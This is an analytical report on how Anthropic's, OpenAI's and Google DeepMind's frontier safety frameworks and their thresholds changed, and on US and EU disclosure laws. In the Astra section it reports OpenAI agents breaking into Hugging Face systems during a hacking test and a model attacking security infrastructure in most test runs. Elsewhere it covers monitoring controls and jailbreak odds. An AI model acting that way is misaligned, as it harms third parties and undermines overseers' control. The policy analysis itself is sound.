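Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos 5 had crossed CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, or CB-2, but it treated the model as having crossed only CB-1. It found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model had crossed CB-1, though some of the evidence was strong. On virology questions that included images, the model scored 0.56 against an expert average of 0.221. Anthropic wrote that it would classify such a model as CB-1 by default unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. The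 policy allowed it to treat CB-2 differently, because version 3.0 had removed the rule that doubt counts as crossing. Had Anthropic used the same default for CB-2, being "near the border" would probably have been enough to count as crossing.

### Mythos 5 under the old threshold

The old threshold required a model to give threat actors significant help, and Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 comes very close to that. The description is about well-resourced actors, whereas the old text gave moderately resourced teams as an example. This difference is small, because those teams were only an example and the "well-resourced" team in the new text needs no more than millions of dollars and some recent PhDs.

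The scale of harm is harder to settle because the old text required weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19, and Anthropic did not tie its statement about uplift to weapons of that scale. Someone could also argue that help with plans full of critical gaps is not significant, although the old text required only that the model help, not that the attack succeed.

Anthropic described its decision on Mythos 5 as much less clear than those for previous models, several of which it had assessed under the old threshold, which was easier to cross. If the decision was close under the new threshold, which required more help, it would probably have been closer still, or have gone the other way, under the old one. On this evidence, it is likely but not certain that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold.

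Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, so if Mythos Preview was below the old threshold, Opus 4.8 should be too. Mowshowitz did not think that Opus 4.8 had crossed the old threshold while staying below the new one, and hoped Anthropic would say so if it had. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* gives a less confident assessment, because Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on two of the biological tests. The post points out that failing to reach the new threshold doesn't show whether a model reached the old one.

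Anthropic released Mythos 5 two weeks after the revision, a similar interval to the eight days between the insider footnote and the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The company probably had some results from its trials with outside experts by 26 May, since such trials take time to organise and grade. It may have moved the threshold because the model was about to cross it. Testing a model near a threshold is also a good way to discover that the threshold is in the wrong place, so the timing fits both explanations.

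### What a different judgement would have changed

Anthropic had planned to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses once a model crossed CB-2, and it did much of this for Fable 5 anyway. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explained that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. In the ordinary apps, these queries went to the weaker Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Mowshowitz found the range of blocked questions sometimes comically broad.

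Anthropic justified the blocking partly by citing state weapons programmes that frontier models could accelerate. The old threshold covered such acceleration, but the new one requires more, so Anthropic was taking precautions against a danger it had just removed from the threshold.

Crossing CB-2 would have mattered more for what Anthropic had to disclose about its security. Under the RSP, Anthropic's Risk Reports must discuss which thresholds its models have crossed and, where relevant, whether the company meets the corresponding recommendations for the industry. For CB-2, these include security roughly in line with RAND SL4. In the system card, Anthropic acknowledged that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing the unsafeguarded model's biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights, but it did not believe that such states were prioritising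 this. If the model had crossed CB-2, Anthropic would probably have had to report that its security fell short of its own recommendation, though it had not committed to meeting it.

### The April 2026 "clarification"

Anthropic had also called an edit a clarification in April 2026, when it reworded its threshold for automated AI research in version 3.1. That edit did clarify whether the threshold in version 3.0 referred to the pace of progress or to researchers' productivity.

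But in version 3.1 Anthropic also replaced the historical baseline, the progress of 2018–2024, with an estimate of how fast progress would be without significant help from AI. This can change the threshold a lot. In Anthropic's example, progress at the baseline multiplies effective computing power by 9 each year, so doubling the pace means a factor of 9², or 81. Suppose 9 was the factor for 2018–2024, but more chips and researchers would now raise it to 20 even without AI's help. The new threshold would then be 20², or 400. A model that brings progress to a factor of 100 a year would meet the old threshold but not the new one. If progress without AI had slowed since 2024, the new threshold would be easier to reach than the old one.

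Anthropic also added a second way to reach the threshold. A model now counts if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, even if nobody has seen progress accelerate. This makes the overall change mixed. Version 3.0 specified the years of comparison, so replacing those years did not clarify an ambiguity. The changelog, where Anthropic admitted to substantive changes, is therefore more accurate than its update page.

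The July revision, version 3.4, weakened the trigger through two changes that reduce the number of models that qualify. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the best pace Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant AI help. In April it was enough that the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration, but now that has to seem likely. In June, Anthropic had already relied partly on past trends when it counted Mythos 5's roughly constant rate of improvement as evidence against a dramatic acceleration.

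### CB-2 in later system cards

Anthropic's later cards still use the reworded CB-2. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, gave only limited help to attackers who could not otherwise develop such weapons. In July, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities, and found it no more capable overall than Fable 5.

Claude Mythos 5.1 was a harder case because it succeeded the model that had come close to the threshold. In its September card, Anthropic again decided, "with some uncertainty", that CB-1 applied but CB-2 did not, and gave Claude Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. The card now described rare expert talent without qualification as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons, an assumption Mowshowitz had disputed in May. Later in September, Anthropic reached the same judgement for Claude Opus 5.5.

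MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines the public evidence for the September judgement and notes that Anthropic depends on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of came from the Opus 4.8 card in May. Trials with experts are slow and small, and Anthropic published six of these system cards in about four months, so it is likely to rely heavily on comparisons with earlier models. This makes its borderline decision on Mythos 5 important for the models that followed.

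## OpenAI's High and Critical levels and Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

OpenAI has kept the names "High" and "Critical" since it published its safety framework in December 2023, but it has changed what they measure. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used them for the top two levels of a four-level scale, above Low and Medium, and gave each model two scores, one without its safeguards and one with them. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only High and Critical, and both describe what a model can do before any safeguards are added.

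The difference began to matter in cybersecurity in 2026. OpenAI first treated a model as High in this field in February. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level, and it began a limited release two days later. The beta would have barred OpenAI from releasing any model that still scored High or Critical with safeguards in place.

### The cybersecurity thresholds

An exploit is a way of using a software flaw to attack a system. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't know about yet, and a hardened target is a system with unusually strong protection. The table compares the two versions.

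| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High: what the model can do | Produce proofs of concept for high-value exploits against hardened targets without human help, or carry out whole operations from a detailed strategy | Remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws |
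| High: before release | Score of Medium or below with safeguards on | Safeguards against misuse that meet the High standard |
| High: during development | Security designed to prevent theft of the model | Security that meets the High standard; safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| Critical: what the model can do | Develop zero-day exploits of all severity levels "across all software projects" without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Develop such exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or carry out the same novel attacks |
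| Critical: before release | Score of Medium or below with safeguards on | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Critical: before further development | Score of High or below with safeguards on; evidence that the model won't start Critical-level tasks uninstructed | Halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, then safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk |

The Critical trigger became stronger by the weakening test. A model that can break all software can also break many critical systems, so every model that met the old wording also meets the new one. A model that can break into browsers and operating systems but fails on some obscure programs meets only the new wording. Taken literally, the old exploit condition was almost impossible to meet, because a model would have failed it if even one program was secure.

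The change to the High trigger is harder to classify. The trigger now covers a model that automates attacks on ordinary, reasonably protected companies, which the old wording might not have covered. But it arguably no longer covers a model that can prove a rare flaw exists without being able to turn it into a usable attack. Overall, more models probably qualify than before.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, from December 2025, describes High in a third way, as covering models that can create working zero-day exploits for remote attacks on well-protected systems, or give real help with sophisticated, hard-to-detect intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Assisting an intrusion is easier than automating one, while finding a zero-day is harder than exploiting flaws that are merely relevant to an operation. OpenAI said it was explaining the existing framework, but a model could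 meet either the framework's description or this one without meeting the other.

Critics had said the beta set its thresholds too high. The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* mostly withdrew earlier praise for the document for this reason and expressed hope that OpenAI would lower the thresholds in the finished version. Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no tester can draw out a model's full abilities the way the internet will after release, so thresholds have to leave room for what testers miss. OpenAI had called its levels speculative.

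OpenAI lowered the exploit condition for Critical without explaining why. The version 2 changelog lists twelve changes, but not the new cybersecurity wording.

### Scores with and without safeguards

Under the beta, OpenAI planned to run the same tests on a model with and without safeguards. The score without safeguards would determine how much security the model needed, and the score with safeguards would determine whether OpenAI could release it. In one of OpenAI's invented scenarios, a newly trained model scores High in persuasion, its safeguards bring the score down to Medium, and the company approves it for release.

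In version 2, safeguards no longer change a model's level. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, and if that version reaches High, the model stays High. OpenAI then argues in a separate Safeguards Report that the safeguards are good enough. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal body, assesses the argument and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership.

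"OpenAI released a High model" therefore describes a possible breach under the beta but an ordinary event under version 2. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which rated High on bioweapons risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Version 2 allowed this release if the safeguards were sufficient, while the beta would have allowed it only if the model had scored Medium with its safeguards in place. Axios also correctly described High as the second-highest level, but since April 2025 it has also been the lowest.

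OpenAI made the change because it considered retesting the safeguarded model a flawed way to judge safeguards. Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests. It will do very badly on a test of dangerous abilities, but an attacker who tries 30 differently worded requests has a 79% chance (1 − 0.95^30) of getting at least one answer if the attempts are independent. If OpenAI bans the attacker after three attempts, the chance falls to 14%. Retesting the model's abilities would measure neither the danger of repeated attempts nor the benefit of the ban.

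The beta was less simplistic than this example implies. Evaluators had to look for the worst known case even with safeguards on, and that search should have included known ways to bypass them. OpenAI also recognised that restricting access to trusted users might be an effective safeguard, though it's unclear how that would have lowered the score.

The new approach is better suited to judging a whole system of safeguards, but it removed a pass mark. Under the beta, a safeguarded model that scored High failed, however useful it was. The new standard, "sufficiently minimize," has no corresponding number. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announces stronger requirements for what those words mean in practice, and version 2 describes the evidence in more detail. However, version 2 presents its lists of safeguards against misuse and misalignment as examples that OpenAI may depart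 from.

The new release rule is stricter in some cases and looser in others. Simple refusals that lower a test score but fail against persistent attackers could pass the old rule and fail the new one. Monitoring that catches attackers in time, without lowering the score, could do the reverse.

### The levels and categories OpenAI removed

OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. That is an odd description of Medium, which was the highest score at which a model could be released under the beta framework. Medium became unnecessary only because OpenAI stopped basing release decisions on scores measured with safeguards in place.

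Version 2 also rearranged the risk categories. The beta covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The new version sets High and Critical thresholds only for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

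OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet these criteria, and now handles it through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still listed harmful persuasion among the framework's high-risk areas, sixteen months after OpenAI had removed it.

OpenAI changed both the name and the content of its model autonomy category. In the beta, a model reached Critical if it could survive and replicate in the wild, get past OpenAI's security to copy itself out, or do AI research fully autonomously. The new category, AI self-improvement, covers only research. Its Critical threshold requires either a superhuman research agent or a sustained period in which OpenAI makes a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

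OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a new list of "research categories", which have no High or Critical thresholds, because it thought the threat was not yet understood well enough. A model that could escape from OpenAI's servers therefore no longer reaches Critical for that reason alone. OpenAI also put nuclear and radiological threats on the list, explaining that it could not fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

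The clearest weakening is in biology, where the names High and Critical did not change. In the beta, a model was Critical if it enabled *anyone* to create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Version 2 dropped this condition, so a model that can guide a complete beginner through making a known pathogen is now only High, and OpenAI no longer has to halt its development. A model is still Critical if it can help experts develop highly dangerous novel agents or can fully automate the work on a biological threat.

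This edit fits the general definitions that OpenAI introduced in version 2. High now means a significant increase in an existing kind of risk, and Critical means a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". Making known weapons available to far more people increases an existing risk, however large the increase, but it isn't necessarily less dangerous than a novel threat. The changelog does not mention that the condition was removed.

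OpenAI made its High threshold in biology harder to reach in one way and easier in another. It removed a condition about helping experts develop weaker novel threats, but it now measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline like Anthropic's.

OpenAI also loosened some procedures. The beta required tests whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled, independent audits of the results, and safety drills at least once a year. Version 2 focuses on testing before release, with extra checkpoints if OpenAI's forecasts justify them. It calls for outside testing when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and such testing is available and feasible. It also gives drills a lower priority than continuous red-teaming.

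### The clause on competitors

Unlike the beta, version 2 has a clause on competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that field. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Anthropic's clause instead obliged it to press the US government for regulation.

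Keeping stronger safeguards than a competitor is a weak limit if the competitor has almost none. The condition on overall risk is stronger in theory but depends on OpenAI's own estimate. The requirement to announce the adjustment seems the most useful part, because outsiders would know that OpenAI was relying on the clause.

Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions without such an announcement. Whenever the SAG judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it must consider the baseline risk from other companies' models. If a competitor already offers unrestricted help with exploits, the SAG could conclude that stricter filters at OpenAI would prevent little harm and recommend release with weaker ones. Version 2 doesn't explain when this ordinary judgement becomes an adjustment that OpenAI has to announce.

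### The missing Critical standard

For each of its three categories, version 2 requires OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model further until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes commitments to halt development if a model gains dangerous abilities before the appropriate protections are in place. OpenAI's version is unusual because OpenAI must write a standard as well as meet it before development can resume.

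In the notation of the weakening test, A(v), the set of acceptable safeguards for developing a Critical model, is empty until OpenAI writes that standard, so development must halt until then. But OpenAI can end the halt by writing the standard itself, and the framework requires only that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. Version 2 may therefore not be as strict as it looks next to the beta, which let development continue if safeguards brought the score down to High.

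The beta also required OpenAI to act earlier. In another invented scenario, OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, once it finishes training. OpenAI must then stop training the model until it has mitigations that will keep the score at High or below. Version 2 also requires additional safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but the instruction to halt appears next to the threshold.

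In April 2025, OpenAI had no Critical models and wrote that it expected to update the framework again before it had one, though it did not firmly promise to. It had more than sixteen months to do so before it designated Astra, and it knew that its models were improving quickly. Axios reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% on it in November.

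### The Astra designation

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, designated Astra as having critical cyber capabilities.

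Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that Astra might have learned about these flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In assessments led by experts, it also attacked a hardened browser, running commands on the host computer when someone opened a web page file. Against a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

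These results support the version 2 designation fairly well, though the post describes attacks on only a few systems and the threshold requires "many". OpenAI evidently did not use the vagueness of that word to avoid the label. Under the beta's wording, Astra would almost certainly have been at least High, but the case for Critical would have been much less clear, because breaking a browser and an operating system doesn't show that a model can break all software. Astra might still have reached Critical under the condition on novel attacks, which is identical in both versions, but OpenAI did not specify in the post which condition Astra met.

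The table compares what each version would have required of Astra with what OpenAI reported.

| | Beta | Version 2 | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level without safeguards | At least High, possibly Critical | Critical | Critical |
| Further development | If Critical, score of High or below with safeguards on | Halt until a Critical standard exists | Some training stopped for two weeks; larger runs held for longer; smaller-scale work continued |
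| Security | Designed to prevent theft | A Critical standard, yet to be specified | Stronger isolation of code and networks; wider monitoring |
| Alignment | If Critical, dependable evidence that the model starts no Critical-level tasks uninstructed | Safeguards against misaligned actions | No attempts to break the rules in two sets of tests |
| Release | Score of Medium or below with safeguards on | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk | Wider release with safeguards; advanced cyber work limited to a small group of testers |

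OpenAI did not publish the score that would decide the matter under the beta. The test results in its post are for the version of Astra that approved security professionals would use, not the default version. The default version might have scored Medium, a level that still allowed a model to double a professional attacker's speed on key tasks. The version for security professionals would probably have scored higher, unless OpenAI factored the restriction to trusted users into the score.

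Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% is less worrying because OpenAI also uses classifiers to screen activity, applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and investigates misuse afterwards. Version 2 handles this kind of layered system better than the beta did.

The evidence on alignment is encouraging but limited. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI used the hardest tasks from that test to see whether models would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The post doesn't give the number of tests in its text. If there were 100 independent tests, a model with a true rate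 of about 3% would still make no attempts roughly one time in twenty.

### Whether OpenAI observed the halt

OpenAI slowed Astra's development considerably but did not stop it. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that some Astra training and evaluations met the new security requirements, while a significant number of workloads remained paused. On 28 August, four days before it announced the designation, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had held back.

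Whether this complied with version 2 depends on when the duty to halt began and what counts as a standard. Version 2 has no general rule that doubt counts as crossing a threshold, so OpenAI could argue that the duty did not begin on 7 August, when it could not rule out Critical. But if the duty did begin then, or if OpenAI reached its conclusion before 28 August, some development continued when it should have stopped, unless a Critical standard already existed.

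By 18 August, OpenAI required stronger isolation for code that models write, network controls that a single breach could not defeat, and monitoring whenever Astra used tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot dismiss the alarm within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. *Path to Astra* added that safeguards at this level must robustly prevent malicious use and rapidly detect and contain misaligned actions.

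Some of these requirements are more specific than anything in version 2, but OpenAI did not call them a Critical standard or refer to the duty to halt in either post. For High models, version 2 contains a two-page list of security practices, from access controls to independent audits. OpenAI may have an equivalent internal document for Critical models, but without a published one, it is hard to tell whether the company met a standard or judged Astra's protections case by case.

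OpenAI's post of 18 August also shows that the company had not yet made the update it expected to make before reaching Critical. It promised to "evolve" the framework and wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the current one. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI applied the version 2 threshold to Astra without mentioning a new version.

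Anthropic dropped ASL-4 before any of its models needed it. OpenAI kept Critical and used it, which gave the public a clear warning about Astra. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, at what it called great cost. However, the public knew which abilities Critical described but had no settled text on which protections the level required.

OpenAI continued to develop those requirements outside the framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this requirement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release. OpenAI also reported that it now trains frontier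 models without live internet access and had held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

These practices could be stricter than version 2 in most respects. But OpenAI wrote in a November blog post that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the SAG, whereas version 2 makes the SAG responsible for assessing the safeguards of every covered release. The post doesn't amend the framework, but its looser wording makes it harder to tell which procedure applies.

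### The same thresholds under other names

OpenAI has also kept a threshold and changed its name. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. Its Tier 3 for cyber offence repeats the Critical threshold of version 2 almost word for word, and its Tier 2 resembles High. Someone who compared only the names would conclude that OpenAI had invented a new scale.

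Reaching the threshold has different consequences, though, because the document does not require OpenAI to halt development of a Tier 3 model. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds sufficient safeguards, and it may approve continued development if the risk is acceptable. The same abilities would make Astra both Critical and Tier 3, but only the Critical label triggers the halt. OpenAI says that the two documents together describe its practices, and that the Preparedness Framework covers cases where it goes beyond what the law requires.

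OpenAI brings persuasion back in this document as "harmful manipulation" but has not set tiers for it. It also defines severe harm more broadly here, including incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The broader definition doesn't make the cyber tiers easier to reach, because OpenAI took the main conditions for Tiers 2 and 3 from version 2, which it wrote with much larger disasters in mind.

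### Who decides at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In both versions of the Preparedness Framework, the SAG gives advice and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. Leadership can also act without the SAG. In the beta, a dedicated Preparedness team did most of the practical work, including running the tests, forecasting risks and sending monthly reports to the board. Version 2 assigns no duties to a team of that name.

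This became relevant in August 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said that the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Disbanding the team would have been hard to reconcile with the beta, but it would not by itself violate version 2, as long as someone else did the tests.

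Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The framework's "critical capability levels" are the levels of ability at which a model could become seriously dangerous. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies, quotes the framework's rule that when a model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve a response plan. Examples of these bodies are two Google DeepMind safety councils and a Google compliance council.

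Under this rule, Google DeepMind decides part of its response when a model triggers an alert, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026. This lets the company fit the safeguards to the model, but two models that reach the same critical capability level could receive different response plans even if Google DeepMind had not changed the framework in between. Google DeepMind's framework also introduces its list of councils with "such as", so it is unclear which of them must approve a plan. OpenAI's framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or a designee.

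## What the law makes a developer disclose when its framework changes

When Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 insider footnote in May 2025, only its own policy governed how it had to announce the change. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted laws on how AI developers manage severe risks, and the EU has a voluntary code. A developer covered by these rules can still weaken its framework, but it usually has to publish or report the new text and give a reason. However, the rules may not apply to the document where the public finds the name "ASL-3".

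### California's 30-day rule

California's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires each "large frontier developer" to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and to comply with it. These are developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model gave expert help with a biological weapon.

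The developer sets its own thresholds and protections and must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law does not define that term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. Each year from 2027, a state department will recommend updates to the law's definitions, but only those that determine which models and companies the law covers.

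The California law also doesn't say how detailed the justification for a change must be. It doesn't require a version number, a changelog or a redline, and the developer may take the old text offline. The law's only record-keeping rule requires a developer to keep, for five years, any information it redacts from a published document.

Developers only have to put a changed framework on their websites. No state office has to receive or approve it, although developers do report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

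The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document or breaks its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that invents a reason for weakening its framework could therefore break the law even if it publishes the new text on time.

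### New York, Illinois and the European code

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law closely tracks California's in many respects. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the same rule on changes, which gives a developer 30 days to publish a material modification and a justification for it.

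According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the Act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, so it would apply to a model sold nationwide. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also reports that New York will set up an office to monitor AI development, and that office might look at changes to frameworks.

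Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Audits could add a check that a duty to publish does not provide, but an auditor who only checks whether a company follows its current framework would pass a company that had just removed a requirement it could not meet. To detect that a safety level had been weakened, the auditor would also have to compare the current framework with the previous version.

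The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. According to *AI Act Documents*, an online edition of these texts, signatories create, implement and update a safety framework. Under Measure 1.3 of the Code, every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Under Measure 1.4, signatories give the EU's AI Office the updated text within five business days of confirming it.

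The table compares the rules on changes.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding since 1 January 2026 | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Which changes | Material modifications | Material modifications | All updates |
| Who must get the new text | The public | The public | The AI Office |
| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days |
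| Reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a changelog |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | None in the Code itself |

A company that breaks its duties under the AI Act can be fined much more, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a company that breaches the Code does not automatically breach the Act, because it may show compliance in other ways.

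The European code also sets a standard for a framework's substance, which California's law largely leaves to the developer. Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The AI Office could use this principle to ask whether a revised framework is still good enough, though a developer does not need its approval before applying an update.

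### The insider footnote under these rules

None of these rules applied to Anthropic on 14 May 2025, when version 2.2 of the RSP took effect. The rest of this section considers what they would have required if they had applied, starting with the case where the RSP was the framework they covered.

Anthropic could have argued that the edit was not material under California's law, because it called the edit a minor revision and believed that models under ASL-3 did not warrant protection against the insiders it excluded. But a developer could make the same argument for almost any weakening it thought harmless, and accepting it would leave the duty to justify changes with little effect.

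The text of the law also supports treating the edit as material. The California Legislature requires every framework to cover the protection of unreleased model weights from theft by "internal or external parties", and tells courts to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes. The footnote determined which internal parties the ASL-3 security standard covered. A court would probably find the edit material, though there is some doubt because the edit is short and the law doesn't define "material".

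Under California's law, Anthropic could then have waited until 13 June to publish the new text and its reasons, 22 days after it released Claude Opus 4 under the changed ASL-3 standard. New York's deadline is the same. In Europe, the Code would have required Anthropic to notify the AI Office by 21 May, the day before the release, if it had confirmed the change on the day it took effect. The Code would not have required it to notify the public.

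Anthropic's own rule is stricter in practice than California's. In RSP 3.4, Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before its effective date and to record the differences in the changelog. The entry for version 2.2 would probably have satisfied California's justification requirement, and it is close to what the European code requires. Most of the open questions about the edit would have remained, because none of the rules on changes would have required Anthropic to say how many employees the standard stopped covering or whether the company's security had met the old standard.

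California's law would have helped most with the suspicion that Anthropic was already violating its framework before the edit. If it was doing so on 13 May, amending the framework on 14 May would not have undone the violation, and the Attorney General could have sued. An employee who knew about the violation could have reported it with legal protection against retaliation if their job involved managing the risk of serious incidents.

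After the edit, it would no longer have been a clear breach if an engineer could easily steal the weights. The same employee would have been protected for reporting this only if they had reasonable cause to believe that it posed a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. The law also does not require developers to report every theft of weights. A theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, or contributes to some other listed harm.

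A penalty for breaking a framework can also encourage developers to promise less. A company that expects to miss a requirement can usually avoid a fine by amending the text first and publishing a justification. It can also write its promises so vaguely that nobody can prove a breach. The rule on misleading statements limits what the justification can say, since a company that drops a requirement because it cannot meet it cannot honestly give some other reason. But if the company had two motives, it might publish only the more flattering one.

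The state would not have had to judge whether the footnote weakened ASL-3. The Attorney General might have examined the question in a lawsuit, but the law requires a developer to publish its reasons, comply with its framework and tell the truth, and a developer can do all three while lowering its standard. In Europe, the AI Office could have asked whether the new standard was good enough, but the answer would not have shown whether it was weaker than the old one, because a weakened framework can still be adequate.

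*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment of developers' policies, finds that some commitments appear to have weakened over time without clear justification. This suggests why even a bare duty to give reasons is useful. Critics can at least test a published reason, as Greenblatt did with the changelog of RSP 2.2.

### A separate document with its own tiers

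Anthropic says in RSP 3.4 that it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, whereas these answers assume that the law applies to the RSP itself. Such laws define "catastrophic risk" by specific thresholds, while the RSP uses the term in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) in December 2025. It announced that the FCF would serve as its framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the RSP would remain voluntary. It described the FCF as covering weapons, sabotage, loss of control and cyber offence, the last of which has no threshold of its own in the RSP.

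There are good reasons to keep the RSP and the FCF separate. A harm that kills 51 people is far smaller than the disasters the RSP mainly addresses, and a single document covering both might serve neither purpose well. A company may also promise more in a document that cannot lead to a fine, while in the FCF it can limit itself to what it is sure it can do.

But the separation also removes much of the law's effect on the public levels. If the FCF had existed in May 2025, Anthropic could have edited the ASL-3 footnote in the RSP without triggering the 30-day rule, unless it also made a material change to the FCF. SB 53 requires the FCF to cover theft by insiders, but if it did so in general terms, its text could have stayed true after the ASL-3 standard became weaker.

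SB 53 probably requires one framework that covers all the listed subjects and lets the developer choose which document that is. Arguably, the RSP is also a framework under the law, because it fits the definition well ("documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks) and Anthropic writes that it "may serve some regulatory requirements". Either way, the ban on misleading statements applies to the RSP, because it covers what a developer says about its management of catastrophic risk in any document.

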